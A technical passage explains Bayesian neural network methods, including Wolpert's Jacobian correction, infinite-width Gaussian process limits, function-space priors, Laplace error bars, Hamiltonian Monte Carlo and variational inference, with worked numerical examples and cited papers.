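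$$J(w)=\left|\det\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial w_j}\right|,$$

the Jacobian determinant. If $k$ equivalent settings of the weights give each function, as happens when hidden units swap places, the posterior density of the function is

$$P(\phi\mid D)=\frac{k\,P(w\mid D)}{J(w)}.$$

Taking minus the logarithm shows that, to find the most probable function, we should minimise $M(w)+\ln J(w)$ instead of $M(w)$. The term $\ln J(w)$ is Wolpert's correction. It does not change the location of the minimum when the outputs are linear in the weights, because $J$ is then constant.

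Wolpert's own example had a tanh output and several inputs, with only one input switched on at a time. Each weight then affects the output for only one input, and $\ln J=-2\sum_i\ln\cosh w_i$, which pushes the weights away from zero. With only one training example for a given input, the corrected cost had no minimum without weight decay. With weight decay it had one or more minima, and the resulting outputs were larger in magnitude than those from ordinary training. In the one-weight example, a prior with a standard deviation below 0.71 is strong enough to remove the effect, so the density of outputs also peaks at 0.

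### Why the correction favours pruning and sharing

The factor $J$ is small where large changes to the weights barely alter the function. Someone describing such a function needs to specify the weights only roughly, which takes few bits, so Wolpert compared the correction to the minimum description length principle. In some networks $J$ is exactly zero:

- If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect. This is a pruned network.
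- If two hidden units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. This is a form of weight-sharing.
- If every weight leaving an input is zero, the network ignores that input. Wolpert showed that $J$ vanishes here for a network with three binary inputs, two hidden units and one output, though the argument depends on the architecture.

Wolpert offered this as a theoretical reason to remove hidden units, equate them or drop inputs during training. But $J$ is zero at these weights, so dividing by it makes the density infinite there, whatever the data. To prevent this, the prior over weights must also fall to zero there, and Wolpert recommended that it fall slowly enough to leave nearby functions with an advantage. One suggestion was to divide the prior by $\lambda_1+\tanh(\lambda_2J)$ instead of $J$, which adds two hyperparameters. How strongly the corrected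 method favours simple networks therefore depends on how the modeller repairs the formula, so the method is a weaker justification for pruning.

### Averages need no correction

The posterior average of the function is

$$\int \phi\,P(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi=\int y(\cdot,w)\,P(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

The factor that converts the density cancels the factor that converts the volume, so averages and probabilities are the same whether computed from the weights or from the outputs. In the tanh example, the average output is 0 and the probability of an output beyond ±0.9 is 14% either way. The predictive distribution is such an average, so a method that integrates over the weights doesn't need the correction.

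Changing the prior instead of the training would also change the averages. If the prior over weights were the original one multiplied by $J$, training with the original weight decay and no correction would find the most probable function under the new prior. But in the tanh example, the new prior would cut the probability of an output beyond ±0.9 from 14% to about 2%. Wolpert noted that changing the prior doesn't solve the problem for the evidence procedure either, since the procedure uses an integral to set the hyperparameters and a peak to choose the weights.

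### Where the argument breaks down

Networks rarely have as many weights as there are outputs to list. If each joint angle in the robot-arm problem can take 1,000 values, a function is a list of two million numbers, but Neal's network had 82 weights. Its functions form an 82-dimensional surface with no volume, so the density is infinite on the surface and zero elsewhere. Wolpert suggested using a density per unit of surface instead, which replaces $J$ by $\sqrt{\det G}$ with

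$$G_{jk}=\sum_i\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial w_j}\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial w_k}.$$

When a network has more weights than outputs, infinitely many weight settings give the same function, and finding that function's density requires a difficult integral. Wolpert considered this case rare.

A deeper difficulty is that the most probable function depends on the scale used for the outputs. Suppose the tanh network is a classifier that gives one class the probability $(1+\tanh w)/2$. On the scale of probabilities, the density peaks at 0.02 and 0.98. The log odds of the same class are $2w$, and their density peaks at 0, where the probability is one half. The problem gives no reason to prefer either scale. The surface density also depends on the list of inputs, because adding more inputs from one region changes $G$. Wolpert's correction removes the dependence on how weights encode a function,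 but not the dependence on the output scale or the inputs. The probability of an event, such as an output beyond ±0.9, depends on none of these.

### Infinitely many hidden units

In his thesis, Neal studied the prior over functions by letting the number of hidden units grow without limit. Write a network with one hidden layer as

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\,h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $j$. Give the bias $c$ variance $\sigma_c^2$ and each output weight variance $\sigma_v^2$, all with mean zero, and draw the incoming weights of every unit independently from the same distribution. The average of $f(x)$ over the prior is zero. In the product $f(x)f(x')$, terms that involve two different units average to zero, because their output weights are independent. What remains is

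$$\mathrm{E}[f(x)f(x')]=\sigma_c^2+H\sigma_v^2\,\mathrm{E}[h(x)h(x')].$$

With $\sigma_v$ fixed, the outputs would grow as units are added. Neal therefore set $\sigma_v=\omega/\sqrt H$, which keeps the covariance at $\sigma_c^2+\omega^2\,\mathrm{E}[h(x)h(x')]$ for every width.

For any finite set of inputs, the network's outputs form a vector. Apart from the bias, this vector is a sum of $H$ independent, identically distributed random vectors, whose variance is finite because tanh units are bounded. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes jointly Gaussian as $H$ grows. If the bias is Gaussian too, the prior over functions tends to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

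This proves that a limit exists, but predictions also require the expectation $\mathrm{E}[h(x)h(x')]$. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, calculated it for units that use the error function, a curve much like tanh. Let $\tilde x=(1,x_1,\dots,x_d)$ be the input with a 1 added for the bias, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of a hidden unit's Gaussian bias and weights. Then

$$\mathrm{E}[h(x)h(x')]=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{2\,\tilde x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\tilde x'}{\sqrt{(1+2\tilde x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\tilde x)(1+2\tilde x'^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\tilde x')}}.$$

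Predictions follow from the rules for Gaussians. If $K$ is the matrix of covariances between the training inputs, $k$ the vector of their covariances with a new input $x$, and $t$ the vector of targets, the predicted function value has

$$\text{mean}=k^{\mathsf T}(K+\beta^{-1}I)^{-1}t,\qquad \text{variance}=C(x,x)-k^{\mathsf T}(K+\beta^{-1}I)^{-1}k,$$

where $C$ is the covariance function. No weights appear in these formulas.

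For example, take one input, $\Sigma$ equal to the identity, $\omega=1$, no output bias and noise of variance 0.1. After a single measurement, a target of 1 at $x=1$, the infinite network predicts:

| New input | Prior correlation with the output at 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
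| −2 | −0.27 | −0.25 | 0.83 |

The negative correlation arises because many hidden units switch from one extreme to the other somewhere between the two inputs. Computing with an infinite network takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ training examples. For small data sets, this is much less work than sampling the weights of a large finite network, and Williams remarked that an infinite network may, paradoxically, be easier to compute with than a finite one.

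Williams also compared finite networks with the limiting Gaussian process, using single-input data drawn from that process. The networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units to match its predictions, but sometimes ten were enough. Networks converge to a Gaussian process only when the hyperparameters are fixed. If all the output weights share an unknown variance, averaging over that variance makes them dependent, and the central limit theorem no longer applies. The prior is then a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each value of the variance, so Williams proposed integrating out the weights exactly and sampling only the hyperparameters.

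### Must a network be small to avoid overfitting?

Neal rejected the usual advice to use fewer hidden units when data are scarce for Bayesian networks. Under the scaling $\omega/\sqrt H$, the prior over functions hardly changes once the network is wide, so adding units does not make the network more flexible, and the exact evidence levels off instead of falling. A modeller who believes that the true relation is complicated has no reason to choose a simpler model just because there are few measurements. Neal reported good results on small data sets with large networks and priors designed this way.

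This differs from MacKay's robot-arm experiment, where the approximate evidence was highest for 10 to 12 hidden units. Neal's conclusion requires scaling the prior correctly and averaging over the posterior. It does not apply to a wide network trained only by minimising the training error, since that training does not use the prior.

Training can turn the hidden units of a finite network into detectors of useful features. An infinite network loses this ability because each unit accounts for only a fraction $1/H$ of the output variance, so the data carry almost no information about its incoming weights, and their posterior stays the same as their prior. The covariance function is therefore fixed before any data arrive. In a finite network with several outputs, the outputs also share hidden units, so data about one output can reveal features that help to predict another. This benefit disappears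 in the Gaussian limit, where the outputs are independent.

### Heavy-tailed priors

Neal found that a different prior on the output weights keeps individual units important. A distribution is stable if sums of independent draws from it have the same shape as a single draw, apart from their scale and location. The Gaussian is the only stable distribution with finite variance. Another is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that a sum of $H$ draws is as spread out as $H$ times a single draw. The output weights must then shrink as $1/H$ instead of $1/\sqrt H$. The largest of them behaves very differently under the two priors:

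| Hidden units | Typical largest output weight, Gaussian prior | Typical largest output weight, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.92 |

These are medians for standard Gaussian or Cauchy draws after scaling. Under the Cauchy prior, a few units have a large effect on the output however wide the network is, and as the network widens, the functions tend to a stable process instead of a Gaussian one. With steep hidden units, these functions can contain abrupt jumps. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) describes using them as priors to reconstruct an unknown quantity with sharp edges from indirect measurements, because a smooth Gaussian prior would blur the edges. The paper also cites evidence that gradient descent can produce heavy-tailed weights without a heavy-tailed prior.

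The drawback is that the simple prediction formulas no longer apply directly. A symmetric stable variable is equivalent to a Gaussian with a random variance, so one can sample the variances and use the Gaussian formulas for each sample. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) applies the Gaussian process calculations to heavy-tailed networks with one hidden layer. For networks with more layers, Neal thought a combination of Gaussian and heavy-tailed priors looked most interesting.

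### Deep networks

The central limit argument also works layer by layer. The input to each unit is a weighted sum over the units in the layer below, so it becomes Gaussian when that layer is wide. Let $K_l(x,x')$ be the covariance of these sums in layer $l$, and let $g$ be the curve that each unit applies. Then

$$K_{l+1}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathrm{E}[g(z)g(z')],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian with covariances given by $K_l$, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the biases, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width of the layer. Repeating the step gives the covariance function of the whole network, called a neural network Gaussian process.

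For ReLU units with no biases and $\sigma_w^2=2$, the variance stays the same from layer to layer, and a correlation $\rho$ becomes

$$\rho'=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\,(\pi-\arccos\rho)}{\pi}.$$

The correlation between two inputs at right angles rises from 0 to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. In a deep network, a harmless-looking Gaussian prior on each weight therefore implies a strong belief that very different inputs have nearly the same output.

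Later proofs cover convolutional networks as the number of channels grows and transformers as the number of attention heads grows. In 2019 Greg Yang extended the result to almost any architecture built from matrix multiplications and functions applied to one number at a time. All these limits fix the covariance function in advance, so none describes how a finite deep network learns features from data.

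### Tuning a network to a chosen prior

A Gaussian process's covariance function can express beliefs about how smooth a function is, how quickly it varies and whether it repeats. People rarely have comparable beliefs about weights, so several methods start from a Gaussian process and make a network approximate it.

One approach keeps a prior over weights but adjusts it until functions drawn from the network resemble functions drawn from the chosen process. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) also adjusts each hidden unit's activation function. This gave close matches with a single wide hidden layer. An earlier method needed deep networks with complicated priors, which made the posterior hard to learn.

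*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) pretrains a prior network. The network receives an ordinary input together with a random one, and learns to reproduce a different sample from a reference process for each value of the random input. The method then adds this network's output to that of a trainable network. The paper applies the method to the search for promising molecules, in which a program uses predictions and their uncertainty to choose which molecules to test next. It cites earlier results that ensembles with weight priors are particularly sensitive to their hyperparameters, and that regularising networks with a Gaussian process prior is more robust in such searches.

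### An infinite divergence

Variational inference offers a way to use the function prior directly. Let $P$ be the prior over functions and $Q$ the distribution over functions that an approximate posterior over weights implies. For any $Q$,

$$\log P(D)\;\ge\;\big\langle\log P(D\mid f)\big\rangle_Q-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

Maximising the right-hand side should bring $Q$ close to the true posterior. In 2018 Shengyang Sun and colleagues proposed doing this with a Gaussian process as the prior. But Burt, Ober and colleagues proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) that with this prior the divergence is infinite for practically every network, so the right-hand side is minus infinity whatever the weights.

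For example, the output of the model $y=wx$ at $x=2$ is always exactly twice its output at $x=1$. Under a Gaussian process whose values at those inputs can vary separately, that exact ratio has probability zero, so $Q$ puts all its probability where $P$ puts none, and the divergence is infinite. If the ratio could vary slightly, the divergence would be finite, but each tenfold reduction in that variation would add 2.3 to it. A network has more weights, but still finitely many, and its functions occupy a negligible part of the space that the Gaussian process covers.

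Burt and colleagues found the same failure when $P$ and $Q$ both come from ReLU networks with one hidden layer but different widths. When the two networks share an architecture, the divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is no larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights, so the bound on the log evidence is at least as tight. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) relies on this case, which means the modeller must again specify the prior through the weights.

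Sun and colleagues had avoided an infinite divergence by comparing the two distributions at randomly chosen finite sets of inputs. The exact divergence is the largest value over all finite sets, so an average over small sets is too low and penalises departures from the prior too weakly. Burt and colleagues measured the effect on a problem with a known posterior, fitting 40 noisy points with a weighted sum of 20 fixed bumps. Every version based on finite sets overfitted. Choosing new inputs at each training step came closest to the true posterior, while keeping one set throughout left the fit partly unregularised. The additional approximation in Sun and colleagues' method made the results worse, and much worse on two standard regression data sets. Burt and colleagues stressed that networks may still approximate Gaussian processes well when the divergence is infinite, because this divergence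 can't measure the quality of the approximation.

Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, replace the KL divergence with a regularized version. They treat the network as linear in its weights near their current mean, which makes $Q$ Gaussian, and add a small constant to the variances of both distributions. This works like adding a little independent noise to every function value, so the model $y=wx$ no longer implies an exact ratio and the divergence is finite. However, the objective is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the log evidence, and a larger constant weakens the prior. In a comparison of six Bayesian network methods by the probability they gave to test data on 11 regression data sets, this method had the best average rank, 1.5 against 2.0 for Sun and colleagues' method. However,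 small ReLU networks underfitted with smooth priors and became overconfident with rough ones, while small tanh networks worked with most of the priors tested.

### The Laplace approximation with a function prior

MacKay's approach of finding a peak and fitting a Gaussian runs into an extreme form of Wolpert's problem when the prior is a Gaussian process, because functions have infinitely many values and in infinitely many dimensions there is no volume to define a density with. *FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) instead defines the most probable function by comparing small balls around functions. A function is a "weak mode" if, as the radius shrinks to zero, the ball around it holds at least as much probability as a ball of the same radius around any other function.

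For a Gaussian process prior with mean $\mu$, this leads to a penalty that a program can compute from a set $C$ of context points, inputs at which it checks the function against the prior:

$$-\log P(D\mid w)+\tfrac12\big(f(C,w)-\mu(C)\big)^{\mathsf T}K(C,C)^{-1}\big(f(C,w)-\mu(C)\big).$$

Suppose two context points have prior variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and $\mu=0$. The penalty is 0.53 for a function with the values 1 and 1, but 10 for one with the values 1 and −1. The prior therefore discourages rapid change directly, whatever weights produce it. Because the objective depends on the weights only through the function, all weight settings that encode the same function receive the same penalty, and no Jacobian correction is necessary. Cinquin and colleagues proved that the minimum of the objective is a weak mode in a limiting sense, for a posterior that allows functions slightly outside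 the network's range. They conjecture that this also holds for the functions the network can represent.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a Gaussian process that expresses the prior beliefs.
2. Train the network on this objective, drawing a new, small set of context points at each step.
3. Treat the trained network as linear in its weights, and compute the curvature of the objective with a much larger set of context points. A low-rank approximation avoids storing any large matrix.
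4. Discard the directions with the least curvature until the posterior variance at every context point is no larger than the prior variance.

The fourth step is a heuristic. It prevents numerical errors in nearly flat directions from producing enormous error bars.

Both papers from this group estimate ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from the velocities of a few drifting buoys, using a prior that encodes known properties of fluid motion. The table combines their results; a higher log probability is better.

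| Method | Prior on | Mean squared error | Log probability of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | Functions | 0.013 | −0.5 |
| FSP-Laplace | Functions | 0.017 | 0.3 |
| Sun and colleagues' variational method | Functions | 0.018 | −35 |
| Regularised variational method | Functions | 0.021 | −6.6 |
| Ordinary Laplace approximation | Weights | 0.032 | −127,000 |
| Function-space variational method | Weights | 0.034 | −23 |

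Every function prior gave a lower error than either weight prior, but the Gaussian process without a network had the lowest error. Cinquin and Bamler suggested that the physics described the currents so well that the network's own tendencies made the predictions worse.

On a 50-year record of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the FSP-Laplace network had a mean squared error of 8.9, against 35.7 for the Gaussian process and 28.3 for a network with the ordinary Laplace approximation. Both networks received extra periodic inputs that the Gaussian process did not, so only the comparison between the two networks isolates the benefit of the function prior. The Gaussian process still assigned the test data the highest probability, because all the networks underestimated the noise.

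With images, the choice of context points, the inputs where a program enforces the prior, matters a great deal. Cinquin and colleagues used the uncertainty of classifiers to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the function prior gave an accuracy of 99.4% when the context points were images of Japanese characters, but 79.7% when they were random noise. The ordinary Laplace approximation scored 80.1%, so the function prior improved on it only when the context points looked like real images.

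More recent methods choose these points with the application in mind. The 2025 package *laplax* includes FSP-Laplace and recommends it for scientific problems, where researchers often know a lot about the function in advance. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) defines its prior by the joint distribution of function values at a finite set of inputs, and compares networks by their outputs at those inputs rather than by their weights. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) predicts the paths of ships with a network that computes the rate at which a ship's state changes. Integrating these rates over time gives the path, so the Gaussian process prior applies to the rates rather than to the path. The paper recommends choosing points that cover the states ships normally pass through, with extra points where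 they turn or slow down, because assuming smoothness is most informative there.

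## How does uncertainty about weights become error bars on predictions?

Whatever the prior, modellers can only approximate a network's predictive distribution, either by fitting a simple distribution to the posterior or by sampling from the posterior. Dropout and ensembles need less computation, but it is less clear what the spread of their predictions means.

### Error bars from curvature

The Laplace approximation gives the weights a Gaussian distribution with mean $w_{\rm MP}$ and covariance $A^{-1}$, where $A$ is the curvature matrix of $M$. To turn this into a distribution over outputs, treat the network as linear in its weights near the trained values:

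$$y(x,w)\approx y(x,w_{\rm MP})+g^{\mathsf T}(w-w_{\rm MP}),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the output at $x$ with respect to the weights. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the output has mean $y(x,w_{\rm MP})$ and variance $g^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}g$. The noise in a new target is independent of the weights, so its variance adds to this:

$$\text{variance of the prediction}=\frac1\beta+g^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}g.$$

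The second term is large when the output at $x$ depends strongly on some combination of weights that the data leave uncertain. In the one-weight model, $g=x$ and $A=25$, which gives the earlier formula $1/\beta+x^2/25$.

According to Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, training is the same as for an ordinary network. Computing the Gauss-Newton version of $A$ then takes one backward pass for each training example, and inverting it takes about as much work as computing its determinant. Some curvature approximations that reduce this work for larger networks make the error bars worse. MacKay found in 1992 that his error bars grew outside the training regions only when he kept the off-diagonal entries of the curvature matrix.

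Fitting a straight line shows why. Take $y=a+bx$, with one measurement at each of $x=4$, 5 and 6, noise of variance 1 and a very broad prior. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&15\\15&77\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives the standard deviation of the line's height, without the noise.

| Input $x$ | Full matrix | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 3.58 | 1.28 |

The data determine the height of the line near $x=5$ but barely constrain its slope. A steeper line must therefore be lower at $x=0$, which makes $a$ and $b$ strongly correlated. The diagonal version ignores this correlation, so its error bar at $x=0$, far from any measurement, is smaller than its error bar in the middle of the data.

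### Why predictions should use the linearised network

Drawing weights from the fitted Gaussian and running the real network with each draw often gives terrible predictions, even though it avoids a second approximation. Foong and colleagues tried this on a sine wave with two separate clusters of data and left the result out of their figure because the error bars would have filled it.

The model $y=uvx$ shows how sampling weights from a Gaussian fitted to the posterior can give the wrong error bars. Suppose the data give an estimate of 1.01 for the slope $uv$, with a standard error of 0.1, and each weight has a standard Gaussian prior. The posterior then has a peak at $u=v=1$. The Gauss-Newton matrix there has curvature 201 in the direction where both weights increase equally, but only 1 in the direction where one increases as the other decreases. The fitted Gaussian is therefore long and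 straight, while the weights that fit the data lie on the curve $uv\approx1$. At $x=1$, the true posterior gives a prediction of about 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and so does the linearised network. Drawing weights from the Gaussian and multiplying them gives a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, because most draws lie off the curve.

In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) explain why the linearised network is the consistent choice. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the curvature of the network function, which is zero for a network that is linear in its weights. The fitted Gaussian is therefore an approximate posterior for the linearised network, and predictions should come from that network. They illustrate this with a two-weight classifier trained on data from a step function. The true posterior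 is skewed, while the Gaussian is symmetric and extends into regions where the real network's predictions are extremely wrong. Linearised predictions from the same Gaussian closely match those from 100,000 samples of the true posterior.

Linearising doesn't solve every problem. Foong and colleagues used tanh units in their Laplace experiments because ReLU units caused trouble. The method also describes only one peak of the posterior, and each prediction requires computing the gradient $g$ as well as the output.

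Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, get the predictive density without a distribution over weights. By the rules of probability, the density of a new target is a ratio of two values of the evidence:

$$P(t\mid x,D)=\frac{P(D,t\mid x)}{P(D)}.$$

One method adds the network's own prediction to the training data as if it were an observation, refits the network, and measures how much the log likelihood, the log prior and the log-determinant change. Refitting for every prediction would take far too long, so a second version approximates the refit. On regression problems, both versions were better calibrated than the usual Laplace approximations.

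### Moderated probabilities for classes

A two-class network computes a number $a$, called the logit, and turns it into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The linearised Laplace approximation gives $a$ a Gaussian distribution, with mean $a_{\rm MP}$ and variance $s^2=g^{\mathsf T}A^{-1}g$. The Bayesian probability is the average of $\sigma(a)$ over this distribution, which MacKay called the moderated output. He approximated it by

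$$P(\text{class 1}\mid x,D)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{a_{\rm MP}}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

The formula comes from replacing the logistic function with the cumulative Gaussian curve that has the same slope at zero. That curve can be averaged exactly over a Gaussian, and matching the slopes gives the number $\pi/8$.

With a logit of 2 and a variance of 4, the denominator is 1.60, so the logit shrinks to 1.25 and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.78. Numerical integration also gives 0.78. Moderation moves a probability towards one half but never past it, so it doesn't change which class is more probable. Moderation still matters when mistakes have unequal costs, or when a program rejects doubtful cases.

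Moderation also limits confidence far from the data. If an input moves away from the data in a direction where the logit and its standard deviation grow in proportion, the ordinary probability approaches 1. If both start at 2, the moderated probability levels off at 0.83, still far from the 0.5 that would represent complete ignorance. With more than two classes, programs commonly draw several sets of logits from their Gaussian distribution and average the resulting probabilities.

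### Sampling the posterior

Neal wanted to avoid the Gaussian approximation. The abstract of *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* explains that sampling can approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as one likes. The obvious way to sample is to propose a small random change to the weights and accept or reject it according to the posterior, but this is slow because a hundred random steps typically cover only as much distance as ten steps in a straight line. In *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, Neal (2012) traces the remedy to a 1987 paper in which Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth combined this kind of sampling with the simulation of moving molecules.

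Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball that rolls without friction over a landscape of height $M(w)$. Each weight gets a momentum $p_i$, and the total energy is

$$H(w,p)=M(w)+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i^2.$$

With sampled hyperparameters, the procedure is:

1. Start with some weights and values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and draw new hyperparameters. The distribution of $\alpha$ is the one given earlier. If the prior is flat in $\log\beta$ between two limits, the density of $\beta$ there is proportional to $\beta^{N/2-1}e^{-\beta E_D(w)}$.
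3. Hold the hyperparameters fixed and draw a fresh momentum for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
4. Simulate the motion with $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each step updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step:

$$p\leftarrow p-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla M(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon p,\qquad p\leftarrow p-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla M(w).$$

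5. Accept the new weights with probability $\min\big(1,\,e^{H_{\rm old}-H_{\rm new}}\big)$. If they are rejected, keep the old weights and count them again.
6. Go back to step 2. Discard the early rounds, and save the weights and hyperparameters from the later ones.

For a new input, each saved network makes a prediction, and the average of these is the Bayesian prediction. Its variance is the variance of the outputs across the saved networks plus the average of $1/\beta$.

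Perfect simulation would conserve the energy, so the program would accept every proposal. Moving in finite steps introduces an error, which Step 5 corrects for. In the one-weight model, starting from $w=1.12$ with a momentum of 1, three steps of size 0.1 take the weight to 1.33, one posterior standard deviation away, and the program accepts with probability 0.97. One step of size 0.5 takes the weight to 1.62, and the acceptance probability falls to 0.008.

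Curvature varies across directions in a network's weight space. The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest determines how far the simulated path must run. Taking too many steps wastes computation, because the path eventually turns back towards its start. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) notes that the no-U-turn sampler, which chooses the number of steps automatically, is now the default in most probabilistic programming libraries.

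Every leapfrog step requires the gradient over the whole training set, because small batches would make the gradient noisy and the acceptance test requires the exact change in energy. Some samplers for larger networks use small batches anyway and drop the test, which biases their samples unless the steps are very small. Making predictions also takes a lot of memory and computation, because the program must store and run every saved network.

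Even with exact gradients, the sampler can get stuck in one valley of $M$. For example, if a single weight is at the bottom of a valley and the barrier to the next has height 20, it can cross only when $\tfrac12p^2$ exceeds 20 and the momentum points the right way, which happens about once in 8 billion draws. Neal's 1992 report added simulated annealing, which flattens $M$ at first and then gradually restores it, so that the sampler reaches a good region faster. This doesn't guarantee that the sampler will later visit every valley in the right proportion.

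### The cost of describing noisy weights

Variational inference also approximates the posterior with a simple distribution $q(w)$, but it adjusts $q(w)$ during training instead of fitting it afterwards. Hinton and van Camp introduced the idea to neural networks in 1993 through data compression. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* starts from the coding view of soft weight-sharing, in which a sender transmits the weights and the network's errors to a receiver who starts with only the inputs and works out the correct outputs.

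In this view, weight decay and soft weight-sharing both transmit every weight with the same high precision. Hinton and van Camp considered this a "terrible waste of bits", because many weights could be quite inaccurate without much effect on the outputs. They replaced each weight with a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and learned both.

Sending a noisy weight looks expensive at first. The sender uses random bits to pick a precise value from $q$, then encodes that value using the agreed prior $P$. But once the receiver has the outputs, it can run the same learning algorithm and recover $q$, and from $q$ and the precise value it can work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so they don't count towards the cost. After this refund, the expected cost of a weight is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and the prior.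 For two Gaussians, with a prior of mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P)=\log\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2-\sigma_P^2+(\mu-\mu_P)^2}{2\sigma_P^2}.$$

A noisier weight can be sent in a shorter message, but it makes the errors larger, and they then take a longer message to send. For the one-weight model with $\mu=1.12$, the message lengths in natural-log units are as follows, leaving out a constant for rounding the targets.

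| Noise in the weight, $\sigma$ | Cost of the errors | Cost of the weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.87 | 4.04 | 5.91 |
| 0.2 | 2.35 | 1.76 | 4.11 |
| 1 | 13.87 | 0.63 | 14.50 |

The best noise level, 0.2, is the posterior standard deviation, and the lowest total, 4.11, is minus the log evidence. This follows from a general inequality. For any $q$, we can write the evidence as an average over $q$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so

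$$\log P(D)=\log\Big\langle\frac{P(D\mid w)\,P(w)}{q(w)}\Big\rangle_q\;\ge\;\big\langle\log P(D\mid w)\big\rangle_q-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P).$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the description length. It is lower than the log evidence by exactly the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior. Maximising the bound therefore brings $q$ as close to the posterior as the form of $q$ allows, and this does not require computing the evidence.

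Hinton and van Camp treated the weights as independent and computed the expected squared error exactly, but only for networks with one hidden layer and linear output units. The input to each hidden unit is then Gaussian, and a precomputed table gives the mean and variance of the unit's output. They also learned the mean and variance of the prior during training, and acknowledged that this was an odd kind of prior.

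### Training with random weights

Deeper networks have no such exact calculation. Bayes by Backprop, the method of the 2015 paper *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, estimates the average by sampling. For each batch of examples, the program draws a standard Gaussian number $\epsilon_i$ for every weight and sets

$$w_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\epsilon_i.$$

The program then runs ordinary back-propagation at these weights. If $e_i$ is the slope of the training error with respect to $w_i$, then the error's slope is $e_i$ with respect to $\mu_i$ and $e_i\epsilon_i$ with respect to $\sigma_i$. Adding the slopes of the divergence gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the whole bound. The method doubles the number of quantities to learn, and the random draws make the gradients noisier. To predict, the program averages the outputs from several fresh draws of the weights.

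Natural-gradient methods take steps that suit the shape of $q$. Ordinary gradient descent treats a change of 0.1 in a mean the same way whether the standard deviation is 0.01 or 10, although it transforms the first distribution and hardly affects the second. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. For independent Gaussian weights, with $s_i=1/\sigma_i^2$, the updates have the form

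$$s_i\leftarrow(1-\rho)\,s_i+\rho\,(h_i+\alpha),\qquad \mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{s_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the slope of $M$ at the sampled weights, $h_i$ estimates the curvature of $\beta E_D$, and $\rho$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. When training settles, each weight's precision is the prior precision plus the curvature averaged over $q$. The Laplace approximation has the same form but takes the curvature at a single point.

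IVON (improved variational online Newton), which Yuesong Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes these updates practical for large networks. It estimates curvature without computing second derivatives, by multiplying the slope of $\beta E_D$ at the sampled weight by $(w_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i^2$. For a Gaussian $q$, the average of this product equals the average second derivative. IVON also adds a correction that keeps the precisions positive. It keeps a running curvature estimate for each weight where the standard optimiser Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, so it needs about the same memory and time as Adam.

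### Why independent weights miss the gaps between clusters

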